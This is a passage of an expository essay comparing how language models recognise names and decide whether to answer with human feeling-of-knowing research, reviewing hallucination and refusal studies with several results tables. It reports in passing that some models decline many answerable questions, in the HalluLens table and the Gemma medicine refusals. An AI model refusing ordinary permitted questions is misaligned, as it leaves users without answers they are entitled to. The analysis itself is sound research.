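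Fu and colleagues point out that they didn't run the same test on a matching model without the added training, so they can't tell whether the training created this sensitivity or preserved it. It seems quite possible that the training created it. They trained *J* to predict correct answers, and an answer that a model gives repeatedly is more likely to be correct than one it gives once, so the training would have rewarded any use of agreement. Fu and colleagues also don't claim that the model reaches its judgment the way people do.

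Models without this training show a similar tendency. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, gave factual questions to four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They measured the link between each question and the model's usual answer as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both, divided by the number that mention either. When the link was stronger, the models on average rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. But these averages appear to include correct answers, which may be more common where the link is strong, so they don't isolate the effect of wrong content as the 1,149 questions do.

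A defender of name recognition could argue that famous names cause both the agreement and the high *J*. Fu and colleagues didn't control for fame, so their result doesn't rule this out. Fame is a less convincing explanation of the Wikipedia result, because a very famous name appears in many articles that don't mention the answer, which lowers the score.

### Changing what surrounds the question

Fu and colleagues also kept the question the same and put a short text in front of it. They used 1,460 questions and removed any text that contained the correct answer.

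| Text before the question | Average *J* | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | .60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | .18 | 42% |
| Related words | .67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | .30 | 44% |
| Related sentences, correct | .68 | 51% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | .77 | 40% |

The name in the question was the same in every row, so name recognition can't explain these differences unless the added text changes how familiar the name seems, which it might. Brown and Bradley's experiment with American states has the same ambiguity.

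The last two rows are harder to explain by familiarity. Correct and incorrect sentences were both about the topic, yet the incorrect ones raised *J* more while slightly lowering accuracy. This may be because the incorrect sentences could include a plausible wrong answer, while the correct ones couldn't include the right answer.

The largest effect in the table is less informative. *J* was .49 higher after related words than after unrelated words, but mostly because unrelated words lowered *J* far below its value for the question alone. Accuracy didn't fall, so the model hadn't lost access to its knowledge. It may just have been less likely to answer "yes" after a string of irrelevant words.

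In another test, the added text was the model's own reasoning. Fu and colleagues had the model work through 440 mathematics problems, then showed it increasing portions of each of its solutions and asked whether it could solve the problem. The AUROC here measures how well these judgments separated the problems it solved from those it got wrong.

| Reasoning shown | AUROC | Difference in average *J* between solved and failed problems |
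|---|---|---|
| None | .60 | .05 |
| First quarter | .66 | .09 |
| First half | .67 | .10 |
| First three quarters | .74 | .15 |
| All | .91 | .32 |

Given only the problem, the model predicted poorly whether it would solve it. Its predictions improved when more of its work was included, much as Koriat expects people to judge better when they have time to consider what they remember. In an earlier experiment with ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, *J* also moved towards 0 or 1 as more reasoning became available. But that experiment compared *J* with the model's own final "yes" or "no", so it shows growing certainty rather than growing accuracy.

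The jump to .91 probably reflects a different kind of judgment. A complete solution normally includes an answer, so the model is rating an answer already in the text, whereas a feeling of knowing concerns an answer that is missing. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), ratings of completed answers also draw on an assessment, formed during answering, of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that these ratings predict whether a model will keep its answer better than they predict whether the answer is right.

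This evidence arguably does not count against the name-recognition account, because mathematics problems seldom depend on recognising a name. A signal triggered when a model reads a name could still determine whether it starts to answer. The account would then need a later stage in which content matters, as Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose for people.

### Errors built on real associations

The content that comes up could mislead a model even when it has learned a lot about a person. Cheang and colleagues sorted model errors into types, and the type they call associated errors, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.

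To explain why such an error resembles correct recall inside the model, they build on earlier work that divides recall into three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model adds information about Obama to the vectors at his name.
2. In the middle layers, it carries this information to the last token of the question, where it will predict the next word.
3. In the later layers, it picks out the item that seems to fit, such as Honolulu.

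If the model links Chicago strongly enough with Obama, it can carry out all three steps and still pick the wrong city. For an obscure person, the first step adds little information for the later steps to use, so the model produces a common city or name that hardly depends on who the question is about.

The measurements in Llama 3 8B fit this description. The vectors at the subject's name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but around 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues also compared the vectors at the last token across questions. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, had fallen to about .2 for both correct answers and associated errors. For unassociated errors it was still about .5, presumably because little information about each person had reached the last token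 to make the vectors differ.

Some of the resemblance follows from the definition of associated errors, which Cheang and colleagues identified by how much they depended on information from the name. The vectors at the name and at the last token are better evidence because they were not used directly to identify those errors.

They next tested how well various measurements could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs for Llama.

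| Measurement | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | .65 | .91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | .58 | .92 |
| Activity at the last token | .69 | .93 |
| Probability of the answer | .49 | .86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | .48 | .87 |

The bottom row is the best evidence for the name-recognition account. Page views contain no information about what the model brings up, yet they identify unassociated errors almost as well as the model's internal activity does. The internal signal that identifies these errors may therefore mostly reflect how familiar the subject is. For associated errors, page views are useless and activity at the last token does somewhat better, which suggests that the model's internal state contains some information beyond the subject's fame. Comparing equally famous people would show how much,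 but Cheang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The refusal training results are ambiguous in the same way. After Llama learned to decline most unassociated errors, it declined only 28% of associated ones, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). After training on associated errors, it declined only 23.5% of unassociated ones. Training on unassociated errors may have taught the model to decline when the subject brought up little content, as the content account holds, or when the subject was obscure, as a defender of name recognition would say. Both explanations fit because obscure subjects produced most of the unassociated errors.

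These results come from questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, put to two fairly small models. *H-Neurons* (2025), by contrast, reports that a small set of neurons can be used to detect wrong answers on both familiar and invented topics. The two findings may be compatible, since errors on familiar topics can be of either kind, but the second is a reason not to assume that errors about well-known subjects leave no trace inside the model.

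### When every name is unknown

Invented names offer a cleaner test because a model has no facts about them. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, landmarks, stars and other things. The questions covered 15 types, such as who a person's father is or which country a landmark is in, with 200 invented names for each type. The researchers counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

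They suspected that some relations make it easy to produce an answer without knowing anything about the subject. To measure this, they used real examples, such as landmarks and their countries. For each example, they took a vector *s* for the subject from a middle layer and a vector *o* for the answer from a late layer. They then looked for a single matrix *W* and vector *b* that would turn each subject into an estimate of its answer:

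*ô* = *Ws* + *b*

Finally, they checked how much closer this brought them to the right answer on examples they had held back:

Δcos = average of [cos(*ô*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)]

A high Δcos means that one simple rule works well for the whole relation. For example, Δcos was .94 for a landmark's country and .62 for a company's chief executive. One model answered "United States" for an invented landmark, "Tedoso Hall". It may have applied such a rule, which can produce a country even though the model has never learned where the hall is.

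The models answered more often for relations with a higher Δcos. The table shows the correlation across the 15 relations and the share of questions each model answered under three instructions.

| Model | Correlation with Δcos | Told to answer in a short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | .66 | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .58 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
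| Mistral 7B | .84 | 48% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .60 | 87% | 27% | 0% |

The correlations were measured with the short-phrase instruction. Without any instruction, the pattern remained in every model except Llama, which answered too few questions to show one. So the relation matters even when the name is unknown, which name recognition alone can't explain.

How easily an answer comes is normally a reasonable guide to whether it is correct. When Lu and colleagues asked about real subjects, the models' answers were more often correct for relations with a high Δcos. Wrong answers for these relations were also more often of the right type, such as a real country when the question asked for one. This fits Koriat's view that people usually judge well because most of what they remember is correct.

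The comparison with Koriat and Levy-Sadot's results on ballets is less favourable. The type of answer hardly mattered for their students when the subject was unfamiliar, but it mattered in these models even though every subject was invented.

A defender of name recognition could reply that the invented names weren't equally strange. A made-up person can have an ordinary name, while a star called "Bolo-03459" looks more artificial. Lu and colleagues had another model rate how real and how fictional each name looked, among other qualities. The link with Δcos remained when they controlled for each rating in turn, with partial correlations between .67 and .70. But another model's ratings may not match how familiar the names were to the four models tested.

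A better reply is that the relation may have affected the strength of the push to answer, not how well the models recognised the names. Three of the models declined almost every question when told to say "I don't know", and Mistral declined 96%, so they could evidently act on the fact that the names were unknown. Lindsey and colleagues found such competing influences in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lu and colleagues recorded answers and refusals but not *J* or any similar rating, so their results can't separate a stronger impression of knowing from a stronger push to answer.

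It is also unclear whether the simple rule is responsible. Relations with a few common answers may be easier to guess as well as easier to capture with a rule. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of different answers, the effect of Δcos was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .09), though it remained significant with their other controls for the range of answers. The study covered only 15 relations and didn't intervene on the rule itself, so it can't show which property matters. Either property would fit the content account, because both make an answer easier to produce.

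Wang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by changing the strength of an association directly. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a surname could be a clue to another fact, as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The surname determined the fact with probability ρ, and otherwise they chose the fact at random. They then trained the models to say "I don't know" about people missing from the biographies, and tested them on other missing people whose names came from the same pool.

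The models declined fewer of these questions as ρ increased, at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The people were always unknown, and their names were made from the same parts, so ρ changed only how strongly a surname suggested an answer. This is probably the best evidence in models for the content account.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the models also became worse at recalling facts about the people they had been trained on. When a surname is a good clue, a model has less need to learn each full name. The models may therefore have declined to answer less often partly because they had become worse at telling known people from unknown ones.

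### Familiarity with the whole question

The name-recognition account is easier to reconcile with these results if it also includes familiarity with the rest of the question. Reder's theory concerns all the terms in a question, and a model has probably seen "What country is … in?" far more often than "Who is the superhero archnemesis of …?" Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often each relation or form of question appeared in the training data. Familiar wording might therefore explain their findings even if no candidate answer comes up.

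Information in the question can be very useful for predicting errors. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, note that Llama 3 8B does much better in some subject areas than in others, so a classifier can predict many of its errors from the topic alone. They estimate the model's awareness of its own knowledge by subtracting what a classifier can predict using the question, and conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question. But these methods are classifiers that researchers train on a model's activity, and the model's own decision to answer need not use the same information.

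Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to rule out cue familiarity. They taught a small Qwen model facts about fictional events, then used ordinary trivia questions to train it to judge its own knowledge. They then asked it whether it knew the answers to questions about the fictional events. They scored the replies with *d′*, which compares how often the model said "yes" to questions it could answer and to questions it couldn't, and is 0 when the two rates are equal. The trivia training raised *d′* from .20 to .65.

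Park and colleagues conclude that the model was using its knowledge because it couldn't have been familiar with the fictional events before the experiment, but it could have become familiar with them during the experiment. They taught the model half of the question-and-answer pairs, and it then answered about half of the questions correctly, so the questions it could answer were probably mostly ones it had seen. Recognising those questions would have been enough to improve its score. A better test would show the model some fictional questions repeatedly without their answers, as Schunn and colleagues did with blanked arithmetic problems. If the model then said "yes" to those questions as well, familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

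## The view that the likeness stops at behaviour

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that entity recognition has much in common with the feeling of knowing. A calculator and a child who has memorised her tables both give 56 for 7 × 8, but they reach that answer in different ways. How serious this objection is depends on which of three claims someone is making about people and models.

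| Grade of analogy | What has to be alike |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The pattern of answers, "don't know" responses and mistakes |
| Same functional organisation | The internal steps behind that pattern, and what each step depends on |
| Same experience | What it is like to be in the state, if it is like anything |

Evidence for one grade doesn't automatically count as evidence for the next.

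### Similar reports

Psychologists who compare people with models are cautious about inferring similar internal organisation from similar behaviour. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that both tend to be overconfident. They cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in people and models. But the study's measure also depends on how many questions a person or model gets right, and Cash and colleagues didn't correct for this, so equal scores could hide a difference in self-monitoring.

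One of the similarities in the review does concern mechanism. Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Koriat proposed in 2012 that people's certainty comes from agreement among the candidate answers they generate. But this compares a theory about what people do with a measurement researchers take from outside the model, so it doesn't show that the model itself uses agreement.

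Steyvers and Peters also describe differences. Many researchers think people become confident by separately evaluating the mental states that led to their answer, and models may not do anything like this unless prompted to. Training can bring people's confidence closer to their success rate, but there is no evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. With training, models can improve at both. An earlier preprint of the review listed the effects of training as a similarity, so even the behavioural comparison is not settled.

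The review treats a model's stated confidence as the true test of its metacognition. It regards the model's token probabilities as indirect evidence, like a rat's waiting longer for a reward when it is more confident of its choice. But stated confidence seems to be the weaker evidence of shared organisation, because a model could have learned to copy it from the many texts in which people say how sure they are, whereas a rat can't have copied its waiting times from people.

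### What the "known" label measures

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found may detect stored facts rather than familiarity, because the researchers labelled names by whether the model answered correctly about them. The features would then be the kind of monitor that Hart proposed for people, and models would have the direct access to memory that people seem to lack. Their functional organisation would therefore differ from people's, even if the behaviour looked the same.

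Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, since a model can get facts about an unfamiliar name right by chance, or have information about a person but not the facts they checked. More accurate labels wouldn't answer the objection, because they would tie the features even more closely to knowledge.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) gives the objection some support. It describes single neurons, mostly in early layers, that respond to one entity across differently worded prompts. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of these neurons removed the model's recall of facts about that entity but left its recall of facts about other entities intact. For most entities, activating the neuron was enough to recover correct facts, even when the prompt didn't name the entity. The effects varied between model families, but in this model, recognising an entity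 and accessing facts about it seem to be closely linked.

That link is less of a problem for the comparison than it might seem. In Schunn and colleagues' model of human memory, people retrieve the answer to a problem through the node for that problem. They feel that they know the answer when that node is active, even if it leads to no answer. The comparison therefore needs cases in which a language model recognises a name but lacks the facts, as Haiku seems to have done with Karpathy.

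*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* avoids the labelling problem because it sorted names by fame, not by the models' answers. It compared 42 famous names with 42 obscure but real ones in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The models' internal activity separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least .96, although the smallest model was not fully reliable about any of the famous athletes.

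That last result understates how much the model had learned about the athletes. An answer could fail the strict scoring for any invented detail, and the small models mostly failed by adding false achievements to a correct description of the person. A more lenient standard required the right identity and sport and no major inventions. By that standard, the smallest model gave at least three acceptable answers out of five for 19 of the 42 athletes.

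Comparing the famous athletes with one another is more useful. If the signal detected stored facts, it should have differed between athletes the model described correctly and those it got wrong. The measures that had identified famous names so well distinguished these two groups poorly and inconsistently. One classifier reached an AUROC of .93 in the largest model, but that model had made errors about only nine of the athletes compared. The labelling objection is a fair criticism of how Ferrando and colleagues chose their features, but the Bielik results suggest that recognition in models depends on more than the facts they have stored.

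### A default that developers teach

A base model tends to guess, and developers have to teach it to decline. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method, R-tuning, which trains the model to give a reply such as "I don't know" to questions outside its knowledge. The sceptic can point out that this training rewards the behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. A model's refusal to answer questions about unknown people is therefore weak evidence that its internal organisation is like ours.

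Training a model to decline can also teach it something shallow. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When none of the test prompts included the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model may have learned to decline because of the instruction rather than because it lacked the knowledge.

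Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that models with a familiarity signal often don't act on it. He asked the largest model he had from each of four families about real and invented Polish names. Three never declined in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% for real cities. It seems to have learned a tendency to decline biographical questions in particular.

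People also have something like a policy about when to answer. In Koriat and Goldsmith's game, students could skip questions to avoid losing money, and in Schunn and colleagues' model, each person has a separate threshold for choosing retrieval. A base model is more like the participants in Blake's experiment, who had to report three letters even if they remembered none. The taught default is therefore probably more like a person's willingness to answer, which instructions and payments can change, than like the feeling of knowing.

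The recognition signal doesn't seem to depend on this teaching. Ferrando and colleagues found features in the base model that affected the chat model's refusals, and they suggest that later training repurposed an existing mechanism. Brzezinka found a similar connection in Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's activity in the "unfamiliar" direction raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing it the opposite way reduced the rate for obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero. Because he applied the push throughout the answer, the experiment shows that this direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally uses it that way.

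Two abilities can serve the same function even if they have different origins, just as bats and birds both fly with wings that evolved separately. But their origins affect what researchers can conclude from the differences they find. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Ordinary chat models learn these at different stages and from different data, so differences inside the model might only reflect its training history. The researchers reduced this problem by training versions of three models on both kinds of refusal under a single protocol, but nobody can train a person and a language model under a single protocol.

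### Recent and long-run familiarity

Human familiarity can change within minutes, and people seem to mistake familiarity from one source for familiarity from another, as the experiments with rated words and background photographs suggest. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so mentioning Michael Batkin in one conversation doesn't make his name more familiar to the model in the next. This objection is about functional organisation, but it also implies a difference in behaviour, since priming should have no lasting effect on a model.

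Within a conversation, however, earlier text can change the model's judgment quickly. In Fu and colleagues' model, adding unrelated words before a question sharply lowered the "I can answer" score, though accuracy hardly changed.

This is still not quite priming, because the added words remain in the input, where the model can use them directly. Someone who rated a word earlier has only a memory of it. The added words are more like the background photographs, which people could still see when they made their judgments. A better test would mention an unknown name several times, without giving facts about the person, and then check whether the model became more likely to answer questions about that person.

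The comparison works better for familiarity that builds up over a long time. Brzezinka measured how closely models' familiarity scores followed the popularity of 1,200 real Polish names, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. For two models that developers had trained further on Polish text, he also tested the earlier versions. The rank correlation with popularity rose from .19 to .36 in one and from .10 to .28 in the other. More exposure to Polish text apparently made the signal a better guide to how well known a name is, much as repeated exposure raises the resting level of a node in Schunn and colleagues' model.

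But a model can learn to answer more questions without getting better at judging which ones it can answer. After Fu and colleagues trained seven models on factual questions and answers, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the "I can answer" score became worse at separating questions they could answer from those they couldn't. In the worst case, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC, which measures this separation, fell from .74 to .52, close to chance. Training the judgment separately afterwards made the separation better than it had been before the factual training.

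In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, practising a problem made people more likely to choose retrieval, without separate training in that choice. This may reflect a real difference in how people and models are organised. But Fu and colleagues measured the model's "yes" or "no" to a question about its abilities, not its recognition of names. Recognition may have changed as the model learned the new facts, even though its answers did not reflect that learning.

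### Whether anything is felt

A person who is sure she knows Simone Signoret's name has a subjective experience, and these experiments don't show that a model has one. This objection applies only to the third grade of analogy, and most of the researchers don't dispute it. Fu and colleagues use "functional feeling of knowing" for a model's judgment of whether it can answer, and say that the term doesn't imply subjective experience. They want a score that helps a system decide whether to answer, look something up or pass the question to another model. They also warn against treating similar reports as evidence of identical cognitive processes.

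The word "functional" can mislead here because it can mean either that a score is useful or that it comes from a similar arrangement of parts. Fu and colleagues define their score by how well it matches the model's success in answering. Many different mechanisms could meet that definition, so meeting it shows a likeness in behaviour at most.

The objection would extend to functional organisation if the experience itself affected people's decisions. Neisser, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Opening a conceptual space for metamemory experience*, write that researchers widely regard feelings of knowing as functional because they guide decisions such as whether to keep searching memory. If only a conscious feeling could do this, a model without experience couldn't have the same functional organisation. But evidence that a feeling accompanies a decision to search doesn't show that the decision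 requires the feeling, and a model's internal signal can influence whether it answers even if the model feels nothing.

Neisser and colleagues also revive a warning from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1989 criticised memory researchers for assuming that what people know, do and experience generally agree. These can disagree in déjà vu, for example, when a person feels that she is reliving something while believing that this is impossible. If we can't infer experience from knowledge or behaviour even in people, a model's statement that it is sure it knows a name is very poor evidence that it feels sure.

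## Does familiarity raise the claim to know when knowledge is absent?

Researchers can test a claim to know something without deciding whether any feeling lies behind it. A decisive test would make a question more familiar while leaving no answer to retrieve, then check whether people or models claim to know the answer more often. Schunn and colleagues came close with their blanked arithmetic problems, but their participants learned some of the answers. Other psychologists have ruled out learning by asking people about things that don't exist.

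### Questions with no answer

Some of this work concerns the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person feels that a missing word is about to come. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) describes how Roger Brown and David McNeill first produced the state in a laboratory in 1966. Brown and McNeill read definitions of rare words, such as "sampan", to 56 students, who raised a hand when they entered the state. In 127 of the 360 states reported (35%), the student rejected the intended word on hearing it and never found another. This suggests that the feeling can occur when no word is about to come, but a student who rejected "sampan" might have been close to recalling a different word.

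Schwartz (1998), in *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, asked 31 people general-knowledge questions, some of them unanswerable. Every participant reported at least one tip-of-the-tongue state for a question with no correct answer. Hagood, Pierre and Fulton, in *Do We Know What We Know?*, reused his questions, 79 with answers and 20 without. Their examples of unanswerable questions include the name of the planet Mercury's moon and the only living reptile that flies, neither of which exists.

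Schwartz's result implies these illusions are fairly common. If each participant saw all 20 unanswerable questions, and each question had the same independent 10% chance of producing an illusion, each person would have an 88% chance of reporting at least one. The chance that all 31 people would do so is only about 2%. The true rate was therefore probably above 10%, though this calculation doesn't account for differences among questions and people.

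An illusory state could still involve something in memory. Someone trying to name Mercury's moon may be close to recalling "Titan", a moon of Saturn. Nelson and colleagues listed reaching the wrong item in memory as a form of trace access. Schwartz's other experiment partly avoids this problem. He showed people fictional animals, some with names and some without, and some participants later had tip-of-the-tongue states for the unnamed animals. They might have been half remembering another animal's name from the same session, but there was no correct name to remember.

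Neither result shows that familiarity causes the illusion. Everyone has heard of Mercury, so a fair test would compare the question about its moon with the same question about an obscure asteroid that also has no moon. A fair test for the unnamed animals would compare them with animals that people had never seen.

Hagood and colleagues varied what they told students about earlier students' success, while the answers stayed absent. They gave the 99 questions to 99 students and told one group that 75% of earlier students had answered most of them correctly. They told a second group 25%, and told a third group nothing. As they expected, the high figure produced more illusory states relative to confirmed ones. To their surprise, the low figure did too. They suspect that students didn't consider 25% low, in which case both groups would have expected to know the answers.

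This evidence is weak because the overall difference was only just significant (*p* = .045) and the outcome was a ratio, which can rise either because illusory states become more common or because confirmed ones become rarer. If the effect is real, it concerns what people think they ought to know rather than how familiar a question sounds.

### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

People also claim to have heard of made-up things, which psychologists call overclaiming. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied it in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). In their first two studies, people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance claimed more knowledge of nonexistent financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another study, people who said they knew a lot about a particular subject, such as biology, overclaimed mainly in that subject.

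People might overclaim to look clever. Atir and colleagues tested this by warning participants that some of the concepts were fictitious, and the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming was just as strong. This is evidence against the desire to look clever as an explanation of the link, but it doesn't show that the desire plays no part, because a warning could make everyone more cautious and still leave the self-described experts claiming the most.

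Their last study was an experiment in which participants took either an easy or a difficult geography quiz, according to Bownds (2015) in *Overclaiming*. The easy quiz raised participants' opinion of their own knowledge, and they then claimed to be familiar with more places that don't exist. Because the places don't exist, neither group had any knowledge of them.

This experiment raised people's claims to know while knowledge stayed absent, but it did so by changing their opinion of themselves rather than the familiarity of the cue. Nelson and colleagues listed this mechanism as expertise, separately from recognition of the cue. The easy quiz may also have had a simpler effect. Reder found that people searched memory more readily after successful searches, so a run of successes may make people more willing to say yes to whatever question comes next.

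Illusory tip-of-the-tongue states and overclaiming show that people claim knowledge they can't have, but not that familiarity is the cause. A familiar cue probably still has an effect when people have no relevant knowledge, but these studies don't test this.

### Invented names made from real ones

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for made-up answers, includes similar questions for language models. One test asks about things that don't exist, using two kinds of names. For the first kind, Bang and colleagues swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They made 8,000 of these names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against databases of real names. For the second kind, they had language models generate 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and searched the web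 to exclude any that existed.

They then asked 13 chat models to describe each thing. Another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and agreed with human judges 95% of the time. In a separate test, the same models answered questions written from Wikipedia articles. Because the models had probably all trained on Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues counted any refusal to answer these questions as a mistake.

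| Model | Accepted mixed real names | Accepted made-up names | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 21% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61% | 21% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 34% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
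| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% | 10% | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 91% | 76% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the made-up ones, by 9 to 59 percentage points (median 37). The cue-familiarity account predicts this because the words in a mixed name may have appeared many times in the model's training data in other combinations, much as the numbers in 25 × 39 are familiar to someone who has practised 25 + 39.

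However, the two sets also differ in subject, which complicates the comparison. There are so many species that an unfamiliar species name is plausibly real, whereas an unfamiliar printer brand is more suspicious. A species name also contains information that a model can use in its answer. The first word gives the genus, and the second can be descriptive, as with "lusitanica", which means Portuguese. When Bang and colleagues asked a Claude model about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", its answer placed the plant in the genus Koponeniella, which comes straight from the name. The model also said that the plant flowers and grows in Mexico, but that it could confidently say little else. Koriat's account could therefore explain the gap as well as Reder's.

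The acceptance rates depend partly on a model's general readiness to answer, which the last column of the table shows. Llama 3.1 405B accepted the fewest invented names of either kind, but it also declined more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer. Llama 3.3 70B declined far fewer real questions than Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, and accepted more invented names. But general readiness can't explain everything. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the real questions and still accepted 69% of the mixed names, possibly because a request to describe something is easier to satisfy than a request for one exact fact.

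Another reason the figures for the Gemma models are too low is that these models refuse to discuss medicines, real or not. Medicines made up a quarter of the mixed names. If the models accepted none of the medicine names, they must have accepted about 80% of the names of animals, plants and bacteria.

Bang and colleagues also varied familiarity more directly. They set their invented businesses and events in places that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often. An invented bookstore in a famous city and one in an obscure town are equally nonexistent, so varying the place is a good way to make part of the question more familiar without adding knowledge. However, their description of the result contradicts itself. They first report that models accepted the fewest inventions in moderately common places, then explain why models made up more about those places, so the result supports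 neither account.

In *Shared Imagination* (2025), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about imaginary content and another answered them or refused. The answering models seldom refused. They also chose the intended answer more often than expected for imaginary content, particularly when the same model or a close relative had written the question. A question written by a relative probably has more familiar wording and also leads the model towards the same made-up answer, so this result too fits both accounts.

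### Well-known names and missing facts

The models in HalluLens all date from 2024. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 mostly newer models. They asked each model what it knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other things, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. Each question included a short description, such as a person's job and field. A model got credit for recognising a name only if it stated a specific, correct fact that it couldn't have guessed from the description. The share of models that got credit for a name is called its NameRank.

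"Unknown" replies became rarer as recognition rose. Li and Shi show this most clearly for 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, which they sorted into ten groups by how many people read each event's Wikipedia article in its first year. The last column follows from the two before it, because a reply that wasn't "unknown" and contained no creditable fact must have been wrong or empty.

| Average readers in the first year | Gave a specific correct fact | Said "unknown" | Answered without such a fact |
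|---|---|---|---|
| 2,415 (lowest group) | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 39,348 | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 251,374 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| 3,312,033 (highest group) | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The fall in "unknown" replies is weak evidence about familiarity on its own, because the models also knew more about the famous events. But when they had no creditable fact to give, models said "unknown" about 32% of the time for the three groups of least-read events and only about 15% of the time for the three groups of most-read events. So when models lacked a fact about an event, they seem to have been less likely to say "unknown" if the event was famous, as the cue-familiarity account predicts.

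The same pattern could arise if a different mix of models fails on famous events. Li and Shi report that some of the 36 models often say "unknown", while others never do and always answer confidently. If the models that fail on a famous event are mostly the ones that never say "unknown", the share of admissions will fall even if fame doesn't influence any model. Comparing events within each model would test this. A model may also know something about an event, but not enough to meet the strict standard for credit, and this is more likely for famous events.

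Li and Shi report that some models never say "unknown" but don't explain why. The instruction was evidently not enough for these models, although a similar one made Lu and colleagues' four models decline almost every question about invented things. A likely reason is that developers teach models to abstain in different ways.

In another experiment, Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directly which name in a pair they knew more about. Each model judged 3,350 pairs and could also answer that it knew both equally well or neither. Thirty of the 430 names were invented. Across 684 pairs that paired an invented name with one the model knew, the models chose the invented name only once. When both names were invented, they answered "neither" at least 95% of the time.

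The three models' choices among real names followed fame. Each model's ranking of the names correlated at .72 to .76 with the share of all 36 models that knew them, but hardly at all with how well that model had answered questions about the names it knew. The three rankings also agreed closely with one another. The models seem to have judged by familiarity, since a model that relied on its own knowledge should have ranked names differently from the others where its knowledge differed. However, the answer scores also depend on how demanding the reference answers were, which would weaken any correlation with those scores.

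The most relevant pairs combined a name the model knew with a more famous one it didn't. The models chose the more famous name at most 9% of the time, though they should have chosen it often if familiarity produced claims to know. They declined to choose either name in 35–64% of these cases, compared with 10–20% when the name they knew was also the more famous one. The unknown name's greater fame seems to have made the models less sure of what they knew, without leading them to claim knowledge they lacked.

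That is not strong evidence against the cue-familiarity reading, because the test was unfair to it. Li and Shi counted a name as unknown to a model if the model had earlier refused to describe it or had scored close to zero. Some of the famous names were therefore in the set because the model had already refused to describe them, and a model that has refused once will probably refuse again. There were also only 14 to 69 such cases per model.

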